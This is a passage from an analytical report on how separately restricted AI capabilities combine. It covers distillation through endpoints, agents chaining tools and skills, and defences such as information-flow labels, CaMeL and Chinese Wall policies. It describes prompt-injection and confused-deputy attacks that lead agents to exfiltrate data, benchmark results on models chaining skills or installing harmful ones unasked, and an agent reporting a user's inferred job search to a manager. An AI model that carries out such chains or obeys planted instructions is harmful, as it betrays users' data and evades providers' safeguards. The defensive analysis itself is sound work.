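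The provider also has to estimate what the user already knows, because Glukhov and colleagues' measure starts from the user's prior belief. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how far the evidence can shift anyone's odds, whatever those odds were before. Under Glukhov and colleagues' measure, a guarantee has to cover the best-informed user the provider is worried about. Someone who has every piece of a deduction except one may need only a single innocuous answer, and to stop them the provider would have to restrict that answer for everyone.

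Finally, a budget works only if the provider can tell which answers went to the same user. This is difficult when the user has several accounts, and impossible for one company to do alone when the user spreads questions across several companies. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes inference from a single response from disclosure that occurs only when someone combines several responses. It identifies this second kind of disclosure as the outcome that controls on individual steps address least.

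### Training a model on the answers

In all these cases, the caller keeps the answers and draws conclusions from them. A caller can also use them to train another model, which is called distillation when the answers come from a stronger model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions.

Training can transfer a skill, which differs from acquiring information. Someone who deduces the head's salary from two answers knows one fact and would have to query the database again to learn another person's salary. A model that has learned to summarise can summarise texts that nobody sent to the original endpoint. Learning a skill usually takes many examples, and it has to be tested on new tasks, whereas information can be checked against the correct answer. Glukhov and colleagues' measure covers only information, because it starts from a particular question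 with a known answer.

The user in the beaver example could save thousands of extracts with their summaries and train a small model on them. If the training worked, she would no longer need the summary endpoint or be bound by its 1,000-word limit. Her model might not handle much longer texts, since it would have been trained only on short ones. The training data would also include no examples of weighing conflicting studies, so this part of the residue would probably remain.

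Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the largest published account of distillation through restricted endpoints. In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can provide the reward signal for training another model.

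Many of the requests looked ordinary. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaign became visible only when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

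These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, in a post that also argues for export controls the company supports. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly. The post gives evidence of the scale of the traffic, but no measurement of how much it improved the other companies' models. The case also differs slightly from recombination in the strict sense, because although individual requests may have stayed within the limits on content, the accounts broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

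Training a model on another model's answers does not depend on fraud, and it can remove restrictions that other forms of recombination leave in place. Filters, quotas and identity checks apply at the endpoint, so they do not carry over to a model trained on its answers. Anthropic considers such models unlikely to keep the original safeguards. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers can recover part of a capability that the safeguards withhold.

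In the closure calculation, a skill learned this way is added to the caller's starting set. Until training is complete, the caller has to use the endpoint every time, so the provider can take the capability away by closing the account. Afterward, closing the account only prevents the caller from collecting more examples.

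## Pipelines that combine tools and services automatically

In the examples so far, a person decided to combine the services or wrote a script to combine them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps and calls other software. It can decide to combine services itself. The user states the goal and may never learn which services the agent used.

### How an agent finds and chains tools

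A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, a file operation or another company's endpoint. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a call works. The host, the software that runs the agent, shows the model a description of each available tool. The model replies with a structured call that names a tool and gives its inputs. The host carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which may use it to choose the next step. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets one agent use tools from many suppliers. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

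A skill is an installable package for a particular kind of task. According to *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), it contains plain-language instructions, scripts the agent can run, and supporting material such as templates. The instructions also explain when to use the skill, so the model chooses one mainly by reading its description. In June 2026 the registry SkillsMP listed over 1.9 million skill files, and ClawHub, a marketplace that scans submissions for security problems, hosted over 65,000 skills. With so many available, finding a suitable skill is a search problem. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) lists one benchmark with 26,262 skills to search and another with about 80,000.

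Once a skill has run, the agent reads its output and decides what to call next. Li and colleagues set four conditions for treating an output o of one skill as a possible input i of another:

handoff(o, i) = compatible(o, i) and observable(o) and controllable(i) and evidenced(o, i)

The first skill's output must be of a type that the second skill accepts, and the agent must be able to see that output and set the second skill's input. Skills that read and write plain text easily meet these three conditions. The fourth condition, that the skills' own files provide evidence for the other three, only makes the analysis more reliable.

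The agent checks whether it may use each skill, but not whether it may use them together. In the kind of system that Wang and colleagues model, all installed skills share one session, so the agent has all their capabilities combined. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path of authority from the path of information. In a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as it passes from the user to the agent and on to any sub-agents, but information accumulates because the agent can combine what every tool returns. They name limiting this accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

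An agent would also do better than the plain script in the beaver example. Its model might find that the dissenting studies all concerned large floods, and search for more like them. But many agents run on models that could write most of the report on their own, so the three endpoints might add little beyond the search results.

### Combinations that no user planned

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) gives an example in which an ordinary request leads an agent to call four tools that read the user's bank statements, calendar, contacts and search history. The search history includes a search on whether non-compete clauses are valid. The agent infers from these results that the user may be looking for a job with a competitor and includes this in a report to the user's manager. No single tool returned that conclusion, and the task did not require it.

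The inference works like calculating a salary from two totals, except that nobody was trying to make it. The agent had a reason to call each tool, and once it had all the results it could draw the conclusion. If Spera's figure of 42.6% for tasks with a conjunctive dependency is even roughly right, agents must often hold several such results at once.

### The confused deputy

An unplanned combination can also serve someone other than the user. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive the debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so Tymshare let it write to any file in the compiler's home directory, which also contained the company's billing file. One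 customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The customer had no right to change the billing file but could give its name to the compiler, which had permission to change the file and would not otherwise have overwritten it. The operating system's check passed because the compiler had that permission.

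Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to write debugging output on the customer's authority and statistics on its own, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using. Blocking the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when Tymshare added the permission.

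Hardy's remedy is to replace file names with tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. He calls such a token a capability, which here means a specific permission rather than something a system can do. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a token for it.

Agents are easier to confuse than the compiler was. The compiler treated the customer's text only as a file name, whereas a language model may follow any instruction in the text it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a form of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to act on text from a tool. Checking the agent's credentials does not prevent the attack, because the credentials are genuine. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*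 (2026) therefore advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for as well as whether it has a valid credential.

Hardy's tokens would only partly solve the problem for agents. The compiler's code determined which token went with which output, but an agent with one token for the user's files and another for outgoing e-mail decides how to use them as it runs, partly based on text that an attacker may have written. The system therefore also has to track where that text came from, which is the purpose of information-flow controls.

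### The three-part condition for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content to steal the private data, then receives that data through the outward channel. An e-mail tool can supply more than one of these three elements, because the inbox holds the user's private messages and anyone can write to it. Almost any web request can serve as an outward channel, even one that only loads an image.

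Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws. The suppliers fixed most of the flaws quickly, usually by blocking the channel that could send data out. But no supplier can do this for a user who combines tools from different sources, which MCP encourages.

Checking each MCP server on its own would catch little. In a census of 1,360 of these servers, which offer tools through the protocol, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counts 121 that take in outside content, 149 that can reach private data and 89 with network access. Only two do all three, but there are 121 × 149 × 89, or about 1.6 million, ways to choose a server for each role, including cases in which one server fills more than one role. The census does not show how many of these combinations anyone has installed.

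### A rule for one agent and a gap between two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's outward channel because it also covers harmful changes such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three in one session should not act autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person's approval.

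In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private information, so a person has to confirm every booking or payment. A second agent can browse and send requests to any site, but has no access to sensitive data. A third writes and runs code on a company's internal systems, and its developers filter out material from untrusted authors.

The rule can fail when a developer applies it to each agent separately. Suppose an inbox agent reads all incoming e-mail and the company's private files, but can only write notes to an internal folder. A dispatch agent reads that folder and other private files and can send e-mail outside the company, but receives nothing directly from strangers.

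| | Untrustworthy inputs | Private data | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dispatch agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Connected pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent complies with the rule because it has only two of the three properties, but the two agents together have all three, which is another case of the union problem. An attacker's e-mail could lead the inbox agent to write a note that contains private data and a request to forward it. The dispatch agent would treat the note as coming from a trusted agent and forward the data.

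Whether the gap exists depends on how the developer labels the folder. If notes based on a stranger's e-mail count as untrustworthy, the dispatch agent has all three properties and needs supervision. That reading fits Meta's stated aim of breaking the path from untrusted input through private data to an outward action. But the "untrustworthy" label then spreads to every agent that reads the notes, and to every agent that reads those agents' output, so a single inbox agent could bring much of a company's automation under supervision.

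The same gap can occur between two sessions of one agent. A new session clears the text the model has been reading, but not the files it saved. Suppose the agent reads e-mail and saves notes on Monday, then reads those notes on Tuesday with permission to send messages. Each session has only two properties, so a developer has to count properties across everything connected by stored data.

### How many pairs of skills are risky

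Wang and colleagues measured how often such properties occur together in real skills. Their framework, SkillReact, scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub for eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network and starting programs. It then looked for ten forbidden combinations, including reading files and sending data, which together could let private files leave the machine.

Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of these (22.25%), the two skills together matched at least one forbidden combination. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged pairs could read files and send data.

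The scanner searched for words and code patterns, so it could count a sentence about networks as the ability to use one. To correct for this, two language models and then a person reviewed 200 of the matches, 20 for each forbidden combination. After weighting by how common each combination was, an estimated 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). This is a share of matches, not pairs, because a pair can match several combinations. If all the matches for a pair were right or wrong together, about 4% of the 211,575 pairs would be risky.

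That estimate depends on a few judgements by one human reviewer. Reading files and sending data made up 42.7% of all matches, but the reviewer examined only 20 of them and confirmed two. One more confirmation would have raised the overall figure by about two percentage points. The reviewer also saw the models' verdicts first and upheld every verdict the models agreed on.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on a risky pair of skills. They directly asked each model to download and run a file, using three pairs of skills that covered both steps. Over nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for both steps in all nine, Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, and Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused in one.

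These results are weak evidence about the effect of the skills. In a control, six models from other companies complied in 17 of 18 replies with no skills installed, 11 of 18 with a risky pair, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The explicit request evidently mattered more than the combination. The Claude models also had a command line in every trial, which can download and run a file without either skill. As with Franco and Gershenson's interpreter, one general tool can make the limits on narrower tools irrelevant.

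### Whether agents form the chain unasked

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether models combine skills without being told to. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, has three parts. The first contains 150 cases, each pairing a skill that can only find things with one that can act on them, for example by changing permissions or controlling a device. All actions took place in a simulated environment. A trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the target the first had found.

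The table gives the percentage of harmful trials. The neutral prompt described an ordinary task, while the explicit prompt told the model to use both skills.

| Model | Acting skill alone | Both skills, neutral prompt | Both skills, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3 | 30.0 | 41.9 |
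| GLM-5 | 0.7 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3 | 25.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 1.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

Most models formed the chain about as often under the neutral prompt as under the explicit one, so a combination can happen without the user planning it. Rates varied much more between models than between prompts, and a newer model is not necessarily more cautious. GPT-5.5 completed the harmful chain about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4.

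The low success rates for single skills are weaker evidence than they seem, because a trial counted as a success only if one skill found a target and another acted on it. An agent with only one of the two skills could hardly meet that definition. The useful result is the rate at which models connected the skills.

The second part of SCR-Bench tested whether a favourable security review would lead an agent to install a harmful skill. Across five models with 401 trials each, the average installation rate rose from 1.1% without the review to 83.9% with it. With the review, four models exceeded 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 25.2%. The agents could install the skill in both conditions, so the review only made them more willing to do so.

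In the third part, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance and privacy. They approved 15.7% of requests after reading unrelated material, 27.0% after reading related material, and 34.0% when another skill also gave a favourable but non-binding assessment. The related material alone accounted for more than half of the increase.

Xie and colleagues also offer a way to estimate how risk grows with the number of skills. The risk of one path through several skills is r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent takes the path and q is the probability that the path then causes harm. With N possible paths of average risk r, the probability of at least one harmful result is roughly

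R = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

If r is one in 10,000 and each path joins two skills in a particular order, 20 installed skills give 380 paths and a risk of about 3.7%. With 100 skills, there are 9,900 paths and the risk is about 63%. Xie and colleagues present the formula only as an approximation. Paths that share a skill may fail together, and an agent working on one task will not consider most of the possible paths.

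### Searching a whole marketplace

In the largest of these studies, Li and colleagues searched the marketplace and tested working agents. They collected 13,598 ClawHub skills that had passed the marketplace's security review and built a graph showing which skills' outputs could become inputs to others. They searched the graph for paths from private data or untrusted content to an operation that a security policy forbids, then checked whether a plausible task could connect each path. This left 612 insecure chains.

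One chain combined two ordinary skills, one that reads projects on the code-hosting service GitLab and one that installs and runs software. Instructions in a public comment could lead the agent from reading about a project to running one that an attacker had chosen. This is a confused deputy problem, because the attacker had no access to the agent but could exploit its permission to use both skills.

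On average, 79.2% of the chains worked across nine pairings of agent software and model. With GLM-5.1, 85.6% worked, compared with 16.5% and 18.2% of the chains that two simpler search methods found. So most combinations that look risky from a list of capabilities failed in practice, which agrees with the low rate of confirmed risks in SkillReact.

The search kept only the most promising connections among about 92 million pairs of skills, so the 612 chains can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The word "clean" also needs care, because a separate scanner labelled every skill safe in only 13.7% of the chains. A second check of individual skills would therefore have raised a concern about some part of most chains.

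In Wang and colleagues' 27 trials with planted instructions, no model attempted the forbidden action, but most of the chains that Li and colleagues tested worked. The Claude models in Wang and colleagues' study may have been more resistant, and Li and colleagues tested only chains that had already passed their filters. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) supports the more limited conclusion that unmodified skills that pass vetting individually can together cover the capabilities a malicious task needs, although an agent may not connect them.

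### Two deployed cases

There is less evidence from deployed systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign whose operators split their work into tasks that looked routine on their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) recounts an August 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR, working with Redwood Research, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages. The OpenAI case shows separate instances of capable agents coordinating, rather than narrow capabilities combining into a broader one.

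## Placing limits on the combination

A limit on a combination must account for what the caller already has. Someone must record earlier calls, link them to one caller and be able to refuse the next one. Whether a provider can do this depends on where the calls go.

### Who can see the calls

| Where the calls go | What a provider can see | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, one account | Every call and answer | The next call, in light of all earlier ones |
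| One provider, several accounts | Every call, but not which accounts belong together | Each account, and any accounts it manages to link |
| Several providers | Only the calls to its own endpoints | Only its own answers |
| One provider and a downloadable model | Only the calls to its own endpoints | Only its own answers |

If one provider sells all three endpoints in the beaver example to one account, the provider's logs contain all 529 calls. The provider can see that the texts sent for summary are extracts its search endpoint has just returned. It can't see what the script does between calls, and its safeguards may not use the logs in time. OpenAI's monitor, for example, does not link stateless requests to Astra into one sequence.

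A customer with several accounts leaves the same records, but spread across different names. Anthropic linked the accounts behind the distillation campaigns it described, but only after their many similar prompts revealed a pattern. Identity checks like those for Daybreak make it harder to open a second account.

The last two cases look alike to a single provider, but cooperation could expose the combination only when the customer uses several providers. Those providers could in principle merge their logs and find it, but the logs would not record what a customer does with a downloaded model. When a downloaded model is involved, the remaining options are to control the restricted endpoint's answers and to limit effects, as a bank does when it requires a signed instruction.

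### Permission that depends on history

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), turned a rule from finance into one a computer can apply. Under this rule, a market analyst who knows a client's secret plans must not advise that client's competitor. The analyst may still advise companies in other industries, and nobody needs to decide in advance which ones.

Their system groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A table records which user has opened which file, and starts out empty. A user may open a file only if

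- the user has already opened a file about the same company, or
- the user has opened nothing from that company's conflict class.

Suppose the system holds files on one bank and two oil companies, A and B. A new user may open any of them. After opening a file on A, the user can still open the bank's files, but the system refuses access to B's files. If the user had started with B, the system would have refused access to A's. Permission therefore depends on the user's earlier choices instead of a fixed clearance.

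A provider could apply the same rule to Spera's example by putting the file-reading tool and the e-mail tool in one conflict class, so that each customer could have either tool but not both. The rule is too strict for larger combinations. If a forbidden result needs three tools and any two are harmless together, a class that contains all three still limits each customer to one.

The closure calculation gives a more precise rule. Let H be the capabilities in a customer's record and v the one the customer now requests:

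grant v only if cl(H ∪ {v}) contains nothing forbidden

The customer can then have any two of the three tools, and the provider refuses the third. This takes one closure computation per request, but it works only as well as the provider's rules. A provider that relied on the flags from Wang and colleagues' scanner would keep 22% of all pairs of skills apart, although fewer than one in five of the scanner's matches were real risks.

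Controlling what people open is also not enough if they can copy information. In Brewer and Nash's example, one user can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, while another can read the files of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first user copies A's secrets into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's files only if they cannot read another company's identifiable information.

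Kessler (1992) objected in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that this restricts writing severely, since a user can write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler proposed letting the conflicts change as information moves. For example, a bank file that had received Oil Company A's data could come into conflict with Oil Company B's files. Neither version helps much with restricted endpoints, because the calling program saves answers on the customer's machine, where the provider cannot control writing.

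The policy also burdens honest users. A firm needs at least five analysts to cover a class of five competing companies, and it may need more. If five analysts each cover a different car maker but have all chosen Oil Company A, none of them may work on Oil Company B. A small business that legitimately needs two conflicting endpoints might have to hire a second person or do without one of them.

Brewer and Nash insist that a "user" is a human being, not a person paired with a program. Otherwise anyone could open both oil companies' files by using a different program for each. Someone with several accounts could do the same. The record also covers only what a person has opened on this system, not what they learned elsewhere. The policy therefore works best with one provider and one customer whose identity the provider has checked.

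### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control tracks data rather than users. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access controls checked whether a user could open a file, but not where the information could go next. In her model, every file, variable and user is labelled with a security class.

Take a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A label is a set of these three categories. If a program combines data with labels A and B, the result gets the label A ⊕ B, which here is the union of the two sets. The notation A → B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, which here requires B to include every category in A. A program may send a value computed from a₁, …, aₙ to b only if

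a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ → b

where each letter stands for the label of that item. A report that draws on someone's medical and financial records can therefore go only to a destination approved for both. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label that both can flow into.

If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, then it may flow from A to C. Denning shows that a sequence of operations is therefore secure if every operation in it is secure. Limits on each endpoint's task don't have this property. Splitting work into 500 small steps doesn't remove a label, as long as every step runs inside the system that tracks the label.

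Tracking also has to cover information that a program reveals without copying it. Suppose b is 1, and a program sets it to 0 if a secret value a is 0. If b is still 1 afterwards, an observer knows that a is not 0, even though the program never changed b. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and a secure system has to account for it whichever branch the program takes. Her model does not cover covert channels, such as a program signaling a secret through how heavily it loads the computer.

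Labels also stop protecting information once someone removes them. The salary database published both department totals, so labels would not prevent a caller from subtracting one from the other.

### Labels for language-model agents

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied the method to FIDES, an agent system they built at Microsoft. Each piece of data carries one label for who may read it and another for whether it comes from a trusted source. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. Before a tool sends information, FIDES checks that every recipient may read it. A policy can also require that the agent choose consequential actions, such as payments, based only on trusted data.

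Language models make this difficult because it is hard to tell which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. In the simplest design, the answer takes on the labels of everything the model has read, so one e-mail from a stranger makes all the agent's later decisions untrusted.

FIDES avoids some of this by storing untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. A second model, with no access to tools, can read a variable and report on it. A policy can accept a yes/no report from this model as safe enough to act on, since each answer carries only one bit. Many such answers would need a cumulative budget, for the same reason that permitted database answers do. The tests of FIDES did not use these restricted reports.

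CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside material. It writes a program that specifies which tools to call and when.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and extracts what the program needs.
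3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks how each value depends on earlier ones.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy and blocks the call if they violate it.

Each value's tags record its source and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). If a user asks for a summary of meeting notes, instructions hidden in the notes may distort the summary, but they can't add a step that e-mails it to a stranger.

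These designs protect users from outsiders. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that such systems assume the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. They therefore address unplanned combinations and confused deputies in agent pipelines, but not a customer who deliberately combines endpoints. That customer runs the calling program and can discard the labels. To enforce labels against its own customers, a provider would have to run the whole pipeline itself and control what leaves it.

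### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. An unprotected agent running on GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks, averaged across the settings, but 152 attacks on it succeeded. With labels and security policies added, the same agent completed 42%, while FIDES completed 50%. No genuine attack succeeded against either.

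Costa and colleagues present this as a gain of 8 percentage points for FIDES over a basic agent with the same policies, but it is also a loss of 34 points compared with an unprotected agent. In the banking tasks, the completion rate fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. Many of these failures were by design, because the task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The policy has to block this even when the file is legitimate, since an attacker could have written it.

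A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces performance in systems where one agent delegates work to others. In AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about industrial equipment, a coordinating agent assigns work to four specialists. The table gives the percentage of 112 tasks that each system completed. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL to also protect messages between agents.

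| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

Using CaMeL in each agent lowered performance by 21.6 points on average. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on the original, single-agent AgentDojo as "comparable" to an unprotected agent's, but these results are much less favourable. Peters-Gill and colleagues find that stronger models tend to lose less, and GPT-5.5 fits that pattern. But Fable 5 lost about 21 points, more than GPT-4.1 lost with CaMeL in each agent.

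The figures also leave out legitimate work that security policies would block, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on where data could go. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to its plan before it saw the data. When a result showed that the task needed another step, an ordinary agent could add one, but a CaMeL agent could follow only the paths already in its program.

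Labels can also become more restrictive over time, because they accumulate as data from different sources mix, leaving fewer permitted destinations. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this "label creep" in a simulator. How much usefulness a system lost was closely associated with its layout, with rank correlations as strong as 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Better layouts reduced the loss but could not prevent it entirely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to remove labels. Removing a label means deciding that the information is safe to release, and a wrong decision reopens the flow that the label blocked.

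### When protected agents are joined

CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the applicants' details to an outside address.

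The first two agents correctly handled the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent included it in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent planned an extra step and sent the e-mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. An inbox agent and a dispatch agent can create the same gap while each complies with Meta's Rule of Two.

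They also prove that the problem is general for the hierarchies they study. Suppose a system has at least two agents, one of which uses a tool that returns untrusted text. If some request can lead an agent to include such text in its instructions to another agent, the text can change the second agent's plan. Protecting each agent separately cannot rule this out.

Multi-CaMeL divides every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter prevents the sender from putting any tool output in that instruction. Labels stay attached to the variables as they pass between agents.

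On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for almost all of the 12.9% average. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapted their methods might still succeed against it.

Their software inherits a flaw from CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss the implicit flows Denning described in 1976. The guarantee also covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one superior and information passes between the two. Agents that share files or send messages in a loop would need further rules. For the guarantee to hold across companies, each company would have to attach compatible labels and honour the others' labels, but ordinary text copied from one endpoint to another carries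 no label.

### Testing combinations before release

Joint testing looks for dangerous combinations before customers can assemble them. The obstacle is the number of combinations. For 100 endpoints, there are

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs

100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples

If each test took an hour, one machine would need about seven months for the pairs and more than 18 years for the triples. Testers can run many machines at once, but someone still has to design suitable tasks and judge the results. Adding one more endpoint creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples.

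Grouping endpoints by what they do can reduce the work. If the 100 endpoints fall into eight types, there are only 36 pairs and 120 triples of types, including combinations within a type. This assumes that endpoints of the same type behave alike. Like the scanner's categories, these types are better for choosing tests than for deciding what to block.

Testers can also start from a forbidden result and work backwards to the sets of capabilities that could produce it. To do this, they need to know the rules that connect capabilities. Spera gives a figure for how many task records would be enough to learn such rules but lists the problem as open in the same abstract, so testers can't rely on the figure.

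A provider has to guess which outside models a customer will combine with its endpoints. Jones and colleagues recommend continuing the tests for as long as a model is in use. They cite earlier arguments that developers should measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do with available models. A small marginal risk at release may grow when another company releases a model that supplies the missing part.

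Jones and colleagues also describe their success rates as a lower bound, because someone could split tasks in other ways or train the weaker model to make better use of the stronger one. A joint test that finds nothing therefore rules out only the methods the testers tried. If a test finds a dangerous combination, the provider can add that combination to a history-dependent rule instead of withdrawing the endpoints from everyone.

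### Limits across companies

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. Many of them screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. But a customer can divide an order among several suppliers, so each one screens only its own part. Some people have proposed that suppliers share records, so that each could consider orders placed with the others when screening.

AI providers could do something similar with a shared version of Brewer and Nash's table. They would need a common way to identify customers, an agreed list of conflict classes and an organisation to maintain the record. They would not have to share prompts or answers, because a provider only needs to know whether a customer has already used another endpoint in the same class to apply the rule.

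Even that much information poses a privacy risk. A list of the services someone uses could reveal an illness, an unpublished research project or a company's plans, and a central list would attract thieves. Rivals might also learn about each other's customers and sales, which could harm competition. Large providers that controlled the conflict classes could use them to keep customers away from a new competitor.

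Shared screening would also make mistakes harder to escape. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is assembling a forbidden combination, and the screening catches 99% of these customers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million customers, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999. A customer whom one company blocks by mistake can normally go to another, but a shared record could lead every company to refuse the same person. Human review and a way to appeal would reduce this harm, but they would slow access and require more staff.

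The comparison with DNA suppliers is closest for narrow, high-risk services, such as endpoints for developing exploits, where providers already check identities. It is weaker for general assistants. A supplier can compare a DNA order with a list of known sequences, but no list covers every combination of ordinary answers that could support a harmful conclusion.

### What current rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for providers of models with "systemic risk". Providers can choose to follow the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain security.

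The Code's recitals, the introductory statements that guide how to read it, come close to a duty to assess combinations. In them, signatories recognise that risk assessment should include, where reasonably foreseeable, "other software into which the model may be integrated". This could cover search tools, agent software and perhaps another company's model. However, the recitals state this as a principle and don't specify a test.

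Under Measure 3.1, signatories must gather information about risks from sources outside the model. An analysis of what other models on the market can do is only one example of a suitable method, and a provider could carry it out without testing the models together. Neither passage requires a provider to run its model alongside a competitor's.

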